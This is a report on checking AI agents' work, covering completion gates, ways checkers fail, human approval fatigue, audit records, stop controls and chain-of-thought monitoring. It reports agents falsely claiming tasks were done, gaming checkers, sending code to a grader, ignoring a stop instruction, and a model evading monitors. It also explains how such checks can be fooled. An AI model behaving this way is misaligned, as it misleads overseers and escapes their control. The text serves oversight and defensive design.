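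A judge may still help with requirements that no predicate can express, such as whether a summary is clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge to a deterministic check, and requiring both to accept, cannot increase false accepts, whatever the judge does. The judge's errors can only add false alarms, and manipulating the judge does not bypass the deterministic check.

A single reading of the state was nearly perfect for checking copies, so it might be enough for an operator who only copies files. For deletions, it missed 9 of 16 violations, possibly because a file's path can disappear while a site still holds some of its data.

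The number of violations depends heavily on the deadline. Of the 56 ordinary copies, 37 arrived, none within 10 seconds and nine between 25 and 30 seconds. A deadline of 25 seconds would have raised the violations from 23 to 32. The other 19 copies never arrived while the researchers were watching, because the agent had made no request or had named the wrong target, so they would have been violations under any deadline.

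### Why looking at the state did not help the agents

The agent had read some state before making 20 of the 21 false reports about ordinary copies, and before making the false deletion reports. A prompt that only tells agents to check their work would therefore have changed little.

In six of the 20 copy trials, the agent found nothing at site B and reported success anyway. In five, it took the fact that the transfer job was submitted successfully as proof that the file had arrived, while site B still held zero bytes. In four, it mistook the total size of the folder containing the file for the size of the file.

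In the remaining five, the file arrived, but after the deadline, though a separate analysis in the same paper counts four late arrivals. The agents had not been told the deadline, so counting these reports as false is a little harsh. Excluding all five leaves 16 of the 21.

The submitted job and the folder's size were real evidence, but for a different claim. The contract prevents this mistake by fixing in advance which quantity is checked. The checker reads the byte count of one file at one site, so the agent cannot substitute a number that is easier to find. The six cases in which the agent ignored an empty site are harder to explain, and they are the best argument for taking the decision away from the agent.

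### What the gate changed

The gate was active in the next round of trials. Of 112 copy trials, half of them with the added delay, 109 ended with an admitted report and three ended as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109 reports, so the true rate of contradictions is probably below 3.4%. All 50 deletion trials also ended with an admitted report that no later reading contradicted. The researchers had planned 56 deletion trials but left out six because the setup had not produced two stored copies of the file to delete.

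The gate did not improve the agents' first attempts. In the 56 ordinary copy trials, 29 first attempts missed the deadline. The system recovered 16 by running the agent again and 13 by checking once more. With the delay, all 56 first attempts missed the deadline, and the system recovered 53 of the tasks.

Choosing the recovery by cause made a difference. A system that only waited would have completed at most 40 of the 56 ordinary copies, because waiting cannot replace a request that the agent never made. A system that always reran the agent would have done so unnecessarily in 13 ordinary trials and 39 delayed ones. These figures were recalculated from the recorded trials, since the researchers ran neither alternative.

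The gate added between 5% and 17% to the cost of running the two Claude models, the only ones with recorded charges. For Sonnet 5, eight ordinary copies cost $1.57 without the gate, and five arrived in time. With the gate, they cost $1.84 and all eight arrived, some after recovery. That is about 31 cents per completed copy without the gate and 23 cents with it, although some of the three copies that missed the deadline without the gate may have arrived later.

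With 100 contracts open at once, the checker used about a third of one processor core and 54 megabytes of memory. Most operators could run it, provided the service lets them read the state they need.

### Telling the agent the contract

The agents might have made fewer mistakes if they had known the exact target, predicate and deadline. Orzechowski and colleagues tested this on a single day, running 56 copy trials with the original prompt and 56 with a prompt that added these details and told the agent to keep checking until the copy succeeded or time ran out.

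With the contract in the prompt, requests for the wrong target fell from 10 to 0, and trials without any transfer request fell from 11 to 5. Violations fell from 23 to 8. An operator should give the agent this information, since it adds only a few sentences to the prompt and prevented most of the failures.

The full contract improved the agents' reports much less than it reduced violations. The agents reported all 23 violations as complete with the original prompt, and six of the eight with the full contract. Better instructions left fewer false reports for the gate to catch, but without the gate, an operator would still have received six.

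### Checks before, during and after the work

A completion contract applies at the end of a task, when a harmful action may already have happened. *TraceGrant* (2026) separates three decisions: whether a call may run, whether it had the intended effect, and whether the whole task is complete. Other systems focus on the first two.

Admission control decides whether a tool call may run. In the Onedata trials, it blocked all 117 calls to tools outside the task's short list. Of these, 64 were attempts to set a storage rule, another way to place the file. The agents were probably just looking for a method that worked. But a standing rule could keep moving files after the task had ended, and a predicate about one file would not detect that.

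*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write such restrictions as short rules, each with an event, a condition and a response. One rule runs before a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Rules can also run when the state changes or when the agent finishes. A rule can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a prepared action or having the model re-examine its plan.

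With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the dangerous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules for the kinds of risk in the benchmark, so the result shows that AgentSpec's rule language can express useful rules, but not that an operator would foresee which ones are needed. When they had OpenAI's o1 write rules for coding agents from a small sample of cases, the rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

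AgentSpec evaluates its conditions using the user's request, what the agent has done so far and what it plans to do next. A rule that runs when the agent finishes could therefore require that the agent requested the copy. Someone would have to add a separate check of site B to find out whether the copy arrived.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) requires a precondition to hold before a tool can run and a postcondition to hold before the tool's result enters a store of trusted facts. In a benchmark of realistic tools, the preconditions blocked 17.6% of calls, often because the model had invented a value, and the postconditions rejected the results of another 11.8%. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0% when both checks were used. It fell to 52.5% without preconditions and to 46.2% without postconditions, so checking the results mattered more.

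ToolGate's postconditions test what the tool returns. When the site name was wrong, Onedata returned a normal acceptance, which could have passed such a test while site B stayed empty. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their test environment was largely static, so it would rarely show data arriving late.

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes the mechanism most similar to the completion contract. An agent proposes that a task is complete, and a read-only checker accepts the proposal only if eleven conditions hold, including that the evidence is strong enough, the task has a clear owner, and no recovery is still running. Any doubt blocks the proposal. The checker reads the claim, the evidence filed with it and the recorded state of the task, so convincing but false evidence could still get through.

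In Nguyen and Tran's records, 1,791 of 1,800 checks ended in acceptance. Only 17 of the checks came from real production work, and nearly all the others came from a single source. Nguyen and Tran make no claim about how many tasks succeeded. A gate may accept 99.5% of proposals because the agents are very good or because its conditions are very weak, and these records are not enough to tell which.

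| Design | What it checks | When | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The agent's past and planned actions | At a chosen event, usually before an action | Stop, ask the user, re-examine or run a prepared action |
| ToolGate | Conditions for a call, and the result it returns | Before and after each call | Block the call or discard the result |
| Verify-gated completion | The claim, its evidence and the task's records | When the agent proposes completion | Withhold completion |
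| Kubernetes controller | Current state against desired state | Continuously | Make or request another change |
| Completion contract | A predicate on external state | Repeatedly until a deadline | Withhold completion and recover by cause |

An operator needs at least one check before actions and one at the end. On the memory server, a rule like AgentSpec's could forbid reducing the database's memory while no replica exists, and a completion contract could establish whether the replica exists. The operator still needs to be able to undo a harmful change.

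### What the predicate leaves out

A completion contract guarantees only what its predicate tests. The copy predicate counts bytes, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would pass. Later readings contradicted none of the 109 admitted copies, but they tested the same byte count and would also have missed wrong contents. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would catch most such errors, but the service has to provide one.

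The success condition in Mansoor and colleagues' simulation covers the customer's status and activation date but omits the number of welcome messages. At the highest fault rate, all 25 runs with the check counted as successful, although five had caused duplicate effects.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate a desktop, adds two kinds of condition. One requires evidence that the agent made the intended change, so it cannot pass by doing nothing when the desired state already existed. The other lists fields that must keep their old values. For the replica, an operator could require that it contains the latest transaction and answers a test query, and that the original database has not changed.

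One good reading before the deadline is enough for a Fulfilled verdict, so a replica that arrives after 24 seconds and crashes after 27 still fulfils the contract. The control program should therefore query the replica again immediately before it cuts the local database's memory.

Someone has to write the predicate. In these tests, operators had prepared a template for each of the two tasks. In a small trial, a model reconstructed the right contract from each of 112 requests, but those requests followed the same templates. A request such as "clean up my old files" is much harder because the user may not have decided which files count as old.

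The study covered one storage service, two tasks and one kind of network fault. The agents' mistakes appear to have been unintentional, and Orzechowski and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion. An agent with direct write access to site B could satisfy the copy predicate by storing any 4,096 bytes under the file's name.

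## How checks fail

A completion contract moves the decision about whether work is done from the agent to a checker, so the operator depends on the checker's accuracy. The checker classifies work as acceptable or unacceptable, and it can err in both directions. Its false-accept rate is the share of bad work it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of good work it rejects. An operator needs both figures, because a checker that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero.

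The operator also needs to know how often the work is bad. Suppose agents make 100 database copies, of which 80 succeed, and the checker misjudges 5% of good copies and 5% of bad ones. It accepts 76 good copies and 1 bad one. If only 20 of the copies succeed, the same checker accepts 19 good copies and 4 bad ones, so 17% of the accepted copies are bad.

False rejections are easier to notice than false accepts, because somebody usually has to deal with the rejected work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, lists 28 faults in its own checkers, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false accepts. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes test software that wrongly failed every test designed to run with several different inputs.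 The fault was found only when an agent disputed the results. Agents have no reason to dispute a false accept, so the count of 2 may be low partly because people rarely look for them.

### Passing because nothing is there

A check is vacuous if it passes when the thing it is supposed to check is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found an example in their own catalogue of agent tasks. An agent had to repair a set of account books, and the checker required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. Empty books meet both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The agent's instructions forbade this, but the checker did not test for it.

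A statement about "every transaction" is true when there are no transactions. A reviewer who reads that checker line by line will miss this flaw, because both conditions belong there. The repaired checker also requires that all the original transactions still exist. On the memory server, the condition "every replica contains the latest transaction" would pass if there were no replicas, and the control program would then cut the memory of the only database.

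A checker's own search can also leave it with nothing to check. Another task in the catalogue was meant to catch invented court cases in legal documents. Its checker searched the document only for citations to law reports named in a reference file, so an invented case passed because its citation named a series missing from the file. Made-up citations are especially likely to name an unfamiliar series.

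Developers can find some of these faults by running a checker on work known to be bad. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes checkers. The system tests each new checker on a known failure, such as the state before any work has begun, and has the model rewrite the checker once if it accepts the failure. Testing on the starting state would not have exposed the bookkeeping fault, because the original books did not balance and the checker would have rejected them. Testing on empty books would have exposed it.

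### Taking the answer from the worker

In a self-attested check, the agent supplies the value that the checker tests, so the check can miss an error even if the work exists and the criterion is strict. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 135 checkers for tasks that span several applications and found that 76 referred only to values calculated during the agent's own run. If an agent got a total wrong and copied it into both an invoice and a ledger, such a checker could pass the work because the two totals matched.

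The researchers remedied this by replacing the intermediate values with known correct ones. They also deliberately introduced errors to see how many the checkers would catch. Without the correct values and a second comparison of results, the median share of errors caught per task was zero.

Test results can also be self-attested. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known agent benchmarks without solving any task. The official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted whatever result it produced.

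Bhardwaj and colleagues found a case that involved no agent. They tested their installation program with a stand-in for Python that reported success for every installation, so the test kept passing even though many real systems refuse that kind of installation.

A checker should get its comparison value from a source that the agent cannot change. The file-copy contract did this by using the size recorded when the file was written, before the agent started.

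### Reading a state that does not last

A check can also read the right fact at the wrong moment. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair faults in applications running on Kubernetes while simulated users kept sending requests. In a stress-test version of one task, a process outside the agent's reach brought a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last.

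In 17 runs of one agent configuration on this version, the agent reported the fault resolved 11 times. Each time, its test write to the database had succeeded just before the fault returned. The agent had checked the real state of the database but stopped checking too soon, and another write two seconds later would probably have failed. On the unmodified task, all 17 runs ended with a working repair and a correct report.

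The benchmark's own checks rejected all 11 false reports. After an agent finishes, an outcome check measures response times, errors and completed requests for three minutes under continuing traffic. A separate safety check restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair holds. It also checks whether protected data is intact and whether the agent changed only what the task allowed. In 782 of the benchmark's 3,000 regular runs, the repair was in place when the agent reported completion but failed when the service was restarted or the fault was triggered again.

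A three-minute check is long enough to catch a fault that recurs every minute, but not one that recurs every night. On the memory server, a new limit for the reporting job could pass the check at noon and fail when the job runs that night. The operator can either keep checking until after the next run or start the job early as part of the check.

### Leaving out a requirement

An incomplete predicate tests something relevant but omits a condition that matters. One check in *From Dead Code* gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs, an agent could get one wrong and still get full marks, since 12 of 13 is 92%. A provably wrong design received full marks this way.

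Bhardwaj and colleagues had five AI agents try to meet the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. The agents saw each task's stated purpose but not its checker. One kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement and reversed the obligation beneath it. Another hid a password from a security scan by renaming its setting from "password" to "passwd".

Expert review catches many such gaps but not all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks left after 93 developers screened a larger collection for faulty tests. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions, according to Zhang and colleagues.

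Some requirements leave no trace that a checker can read. *Veritas* instructs the model to mark these as unchecked instead of inventing a substitute criterion. An operator can then see which requirements a pass does not cover, although the checker still can't verify them.

### Keeping the agent away from the checker

*Bounded Loops* describes a system that runs each task as a loop. The agent, called the worker, attempts the task, and a gate then tests the resulting files. The agent cannot write to the gate, which here includes the checker. The loop ends when the gate passes the work, when the agent has used up its budget of attempts, or when several attempts in a row change nothing.

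After every turn, the software scans the files that the agent must not change, including the checker's code and reference data, and ends the run if any have changed. It also looks for new configuration files that alter which tests run, because an agent could use one to skip a failing test without editing the checker.

Protecting files may not be enough if the agent can reach the checker in other ways. In an early version of the *Incident-Arena* tasks, Claude Opus 5 sent a request containing disguised code to the system's grader, which ran the code. Fu and colleagues blame their own poorly built environment, which lacked required submission criteria.

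Each verdict goes into a ledger, a file to which the software only adds entries. Every entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Anyone with a copy of the run's folder can check the hashes without running the task again.

The hash chain does not protect the last entry, which holds the final verdict, because no entry follows it. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every hash. The operator therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the agent cannot change it.

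The proven limit on the number of attempts holds only if every step ends and nobody has to approve anything. A proof also doesn't help if the software differs from its description. For four releases, the ledger software did not write the hash chain that the theorem about tampering relied on.

### From 47 faults to none, and then 23.3%

The proofs guarantee a verdict for every finished step, but only measurement can show how often a gate passes bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this on their own catalogue of 69 legal, financial, clinical and software tasks. They took files that a gate had accepted, damaged them in known ways and submitted the damaged versions, called mutants. Some of the damage was mechanical, such as emptying a file or replacing its text with filler. The rest came from the five agents that tried to get around the requirements.

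The method found 47 faults in gates that had already passed review and shipped. The paper calls all of them vacuous, but its breakdown lists several kinds of fault. In 20 cases a gate accepted bad work, and in 14 it still did so after an incomplete repair, so the total probably counts some gates twice. Another 2 cases were false rejections. In the remaining 11, a gate reported that it could not judge the work when it should have rejected it.

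Faults of this last kind also distorted the measured false-accept rate. At one stage, 84 of the 233 mechanical mutants received no verdict and dropped out of the calculation, so the rate looked perfect partly because difficult cases were missing.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 mutants that should have failed, which puts the true acceptance rate for this kind of damage below about 1.8%. But the same mutants had guided the repairs, so Bhardwaj and colleagues froze the gates and applied new mutation operators, the rules for damaging a file. These removed a file's content but kept its structure, for example by leaving headings with no text under them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 of these mutants, or 23.3%. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate for this damage could be anywhere from 14% to 35%.

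The raw count was 21 of 67. Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed all 21 and excluded seven in which the damage had not violated the task's requirement. For instance, one task required that tests contain no fixed waiting times, which is true of an emptied test.

Three of the 14 remaining cases came from an earlier, incomplete repair. One gate had accepted an operations manual with all seven required headings but no text. The developers fixed that gate but not three others with the same fault, and one of these still accepted a data-processing agreement with empty clauses.

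The same project produced the tasks, the gates and the mutation operators, so a mistake nobody on the project imagined could be missing from all three. The results also don't show how often real agents submit work damaged in these ways. Neither figure is therefore a sound estimate for anyone else's checkers. The jump from zero to 23.3% is still a strong reason to distrust a perfect score on the cases developers used to repair a checker.

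Other groups have measured very different error rates. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), human annotators judged 200 cases without seeing the checker's verdicts. Measured against their judgments, the checker wrongly accepted two cases and wrongly rejected two. *TeamBench* (2026) studied teams of agents in which one model checks the others' work, and compared that model's verdicts with a deterministic grader's in 1,083 runs. The model accepted about half of the incomplete work.

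| What was tested | False accepts | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in *Bounded Loops*, mutants used for repairs | 0 of 209 | 0 of 62 |
| The same gates, fresh mutants | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 0 of 35 |
| Checker for scientific tasks | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Models checking other agents' work | 49.4% | 6.6% |

These rates depend on who decides what counts as bad work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds false-accept rates above 20% for the built-in checkers of several benchmarks, but it measures them against its own checker. Its guidelines are also stricter than some human judgements. The researchers counted 8 of 30 sampled runs as failures, although human annotators had marked all 30 as successful.

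### What retries do to the error rate

A measured rate applies to one submission, but most systems let an agent try again after a rejection. Suppose an agent submits n different broken versions, and each has the same independent chance a of passing. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a, the chance that the check accepts broken work on a single attempt, is 1.8% (the upper limit from the 209 mutants), broken work has a 17% chance of being accepted within ten attempts. If a is 23.3%, it has a 55% chance within three.

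The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. A deterministic checker gives an unchanged file the same verdict every time, so resubmitting it gains nothing. An agent that reads the reason for each rejection may get faulty work accepted more often than the formula predicts, because it can learn to satisfy the checker without fixing the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring whether the false-accept rate changes from one attempt to the next, but have not yet done so.

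Retries are much safer when the agent has a good chance of doing the task correctly. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability q, correct work always passes, and the agent stops at the first acceptance. The share of accepted results that are broken is then:

(1 − q)a / (q + (1 − q)a)

If a checker accepts 23.3% of broken attempts and every correct one, 19% of the accepted results are broken when half of the attempts are correct, and 68% are broken when only a tenth are. Allowing more attempts gets more tasks accepted but doesn't lower the share that are broken. An operator who knows that an agent rarely succeeds at a task should give it few attempts, even if the checker looks reliable.

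### When the work and the check share a mistake

Models now write many checkers as well as the work being checked. A mistake in both can pass every time, whatever the checker's average error rate. Suppose an operator wants the database on the memory server to have 32 gigabytes, counted as 32 × 2³⁰ bytes, but a model sets the limit to 32 billion bytes, which is about 7% too low. If the same model wrote the checker with the same conversion error, the limit would pass. Protecting the checker's files from tampering would not help, because the error does not come from tampering.

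There is some evidence that copies of a model fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one did. Using different models reduced this overlap, but choosing them from different companies made no significant further difference.

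The experiment compared two agents rather than an agent and a checker program. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, since a mistake by the first agent can spoil the second agent's input. A direct test would have one model produce broken work, then compare how much of it gets past a checker written by the same model and a checker written by a different one. *Bounded Loops* proposes this test but does not carry it out. Until someone does, having a different model write the checker is a sensible precaution, though the two models may still share some mistakes.

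### Adding a model judge

If an operator adds a model judge to cover requirements that a deterministic check cannot express, work should be accepted only when it passes both. This cannot add false accepts, because bad work still has to pass the deterministic check, but the judge may reject good work.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 submissions are good and 200 are bad. A deterministic check with a 5% false-accept rate and a 2% false-rejection rate accepts 784 good submissions and 10 bad ones. A judge with the error rates from *TeamBench* accepts about 99 of the bad submissions and rejects about 53 of the good ones. If both must accept a submission, they accept at most 10 bad ones but reject up to 53 more good ones than the check alone. If either can accept it, they accept at least 99 bad ones.

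A language model used as a judge may catch nothing that the existing rules miss. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two small GPT models 24 files of network evidence, each with one planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot, that the system's existing rules had missed. Both models accepted all 24 files. A new rule-based checker rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it for exactly the four types of defect they had planted. Once an operator can describe a defect precisely, a rule is the better tool. Advani found that confident wording can also mislead a judge, but it doesn't affect the byte count at site B.

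Adding a judge that can only reject work that a deterministic check has passed cannot increase false accepts on a single submission, but it can when the agent may retry. Suppose half of all attempts are correct and the deterministic check passes all correct work and 5% of broken work. With unlimited retries, 4.8% of accepted results are broken. If a judge then rejects a fifth of the correct work but none of the broken work that passed the check, the figure rises to 5.9%, because some agents whose correct work was rejected later submit broken work that is accepted. An operator can avoid this by sending work that only the judge rejects to a person instead of back to the agent.

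## What human operators can oversee

Sending rejected work to a person helps only if that person has time to review it. A model that decides every 100 milliseconds, the pace AKTS's developers intend, makes 864,000 decisions a day. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 7,200 hours, the daily work of 900 people on eight-hour shifts. Thirty seconds is realistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to approve or refuse an agent's request, depending on how much information the screen showed. Even the memory server, with one decision a minute, would need 12 hours of review a day.

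Operators can review the things that govern many decisions at once, such as the list of permitted actions and the predicates. These need attention only when someone changes them, though a mistake in one can affect thousands of decisions. Operators can also look into exceptions, such as blocked actions, and check a random sample of ordinary decisions.

Sampling finds common faults but will usually miss rare ones. Checking 300 decisions takes two and a half hours. If all 300 are sound, the operator can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of all decisions are wrong, but that could still mean more than 8,000 wrong decisions a day. A single disastrous decision would have about a 1 in 2,900 chance of appearing in the sample, so the operator has to block potentially disastrous actions in advance or require a person to approve them.

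### Approval requests

An approval request pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses its next action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention, which it calls "approval fatigue."

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

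Anthropic published these figures to support a product change. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work. But they did so badly even at the start that reducing the number of prompts would not be enough. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

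Developers' own accounts, from two unrepresentative samples, are only slightly more reassuring. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of those who answered, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%).

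Some approval prompts give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know where the file came from. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

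| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance, so the extra information accounts for most of the gain. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, and they were probably more alert than usual because half of the requests were bad.

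Asking a human reviewer to approve every action may also let more dangerous actions through than asking only about the riskiest ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. This reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions when the system sent every action for review, and 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, and Anthropic's testers suggest that a real reviewer is much less reliable from the start.

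An agent can ask operators for approval less often and on larger questions, such as whole plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may simply have more opinions about plans, but they do seem to read them. Another option is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only before acting outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut the number of prompts by 84%. Someone then has to configure the sandbox correctly.

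Standing rules help only if they allow or forbid an action without asking anyone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them beyond its task. People who judged every action separately blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, while those who first wrote standing rules blocked only about 40%. The rule-writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. On the memory server, a rule that the agent may never delete a volume works overnight without anyone's attention, while a rule that it must ask first depends on whoever is awake to answer.

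### What an audit record must contain

Because people see so few actions beforehand, they need a record to examine afterwards. Only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit what their agents do, while 57.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents want lasting information or audit logs.

The executor, the program that carries out the model's decisions, should write the record of the model's actions. It handles the exact request and receives the response, whereas the model can only give its own account, which may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues' design works this way. A recorder outside the agent captures each call with its arguments and effects, and tracks which files the agent made from which others, without using the agent's account.

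For the change to the cache's limit on the memory server, a useful record would contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time, model version and credential | 02:14:07, the model's version number, the memory-tuning account | Which system acted, and with what authority? |
| Input | The telemetry and notes that the model received | Did the model have correct information? |
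| Proposal | Cache limit of 14 gigabytes | What did the model decide? |
| Action | Old limit 20 × 2³⁰ bytes, new limit 14 × 2³⁰ bytes | Did the executor carry out the proposal, and how can someone undo it? |
| Permission | The rule that allowed the change, or the person who approved it and the text on their screen | Who or what allowed it? |
| Result | The limit read back from the kernel, and response times a minute later | What happened? |
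| Check | The version of the predicate, the readings and the verdict | Why did the system accept the result? |

The executor should also record proposals it refuses, because a sudden rise in refusals may be an early sign of trouble. It can store the model's explanation too, labelled as a claim that an investigator can test later with the saved input.

At one kilobyte per record, a day's 864,000 decisions take up less than a gigabyte, so an operator can keep them all and search them by program. The records need the same protection from the agent as the ledger of verdicts in *Bounded Loops*.

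### Stopping the model

A stop instruction typed into the conversation is only more text for the model to process. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

A reliable stop control acts on the executor. It revokes the agent's credentials and closes the path by which decisions reach the kernel or the cloud provider. It does not depend on the model receiving or responding to a message. The agent's own credentials must not give access to this control, or the agent could switch itself back on.

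The operator needs a default policy that works after the model has stopped, such as Linux's standard scheduling in AKTS. For the memory server, this could be the original limits of 32, 20 and 8 gigabytes. Restoring those limits may first require taking memory back from other jobs, for example if the control program has cut the local database to 8 gigabytes and given them the rest. Stopping halfway through a copy also leaves an incomplete replica. The executor should normally undo or finish the current transaction before it switches to the default, unless continuing would do harm. An operator should rehearse the switch under realistic load so that it isn't first tested in an emergency.

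A button is also slow, because a person must first notice the problem. If an engineer takes five minutes to notice, a model that decides every 100 milliseconds makes another 3,000 decisions in that time. The executor can therefore give each of the model's policies an expiry time and return to the default unless a valid new decision arrives. It can also return to the default when telemetry crosses a fixed limit, for example when database response times have stayed above 200 milliseconds for a full minute. Neither trigger relies on the model to detect a problem.

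### When a check reaches no verdict

If a checker cannot read enough to decide, the executor should hold back every action that depends on the result and alert a person. Yan's permission program, for example, prompts the user when its classifier fails or has low confidence.

On a server, the alert should go to the engineer on call for the affected service, who needs the authority to use the stop control. The engineer also needs direct access to external state, not just the agent's summary of the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can observe the loop independently of the agent.

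If the checker cannot reach the machine that should hold the database replica, the alert should name the replica, give the last successful reading, and state which action is waiting, in this case cutting the local database from 32 gigabytes to 8. If nobody answers, the database stays at 32 gigabytes. The reporting job may then finish late, but that is a much smaller loss than a failed database.

Alerts can overload people as easily as approval requests can. If one in a thousand of the 864,000 daily decisions ended without a verdict, there would be 864 alerts, or more than seven hours of work at 30 seconds each. A single broken checker might cause all of them, so the system should group alerts by cause. The team that maintains the checker should also receive the alerts, since the engineer on call may be unable to repair the checker.

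### Monitoring sequences and written reasoning

A person or program that judges each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company then built new evaluations from these incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

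OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier sessions. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The test is weak evidence of how much such a monitor catches, because OpenAI published no detection rate and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the replays. The need for a monitor is still clear. If a rule on the memory server allows changes of up to 2 gigabytes, a model that decides once a minute could shrink the cache from 20 gigabytes to 2 in nine permitted steps. In this simple case, the operator can limit the total change per hour instead of adding a second model.

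Monitors can also read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which sometimes reveals a plan before the model acts on it, but this source is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, or how well others can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, has fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial". In tests, Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

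Those tests were adversarial, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text. Still, OpenAI treats the model's training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

Later models may be harder still to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts are alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that can repeat part of its computation internally without writing anything down. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they do not necessarily think that it has made Astra itself harder to monitor.

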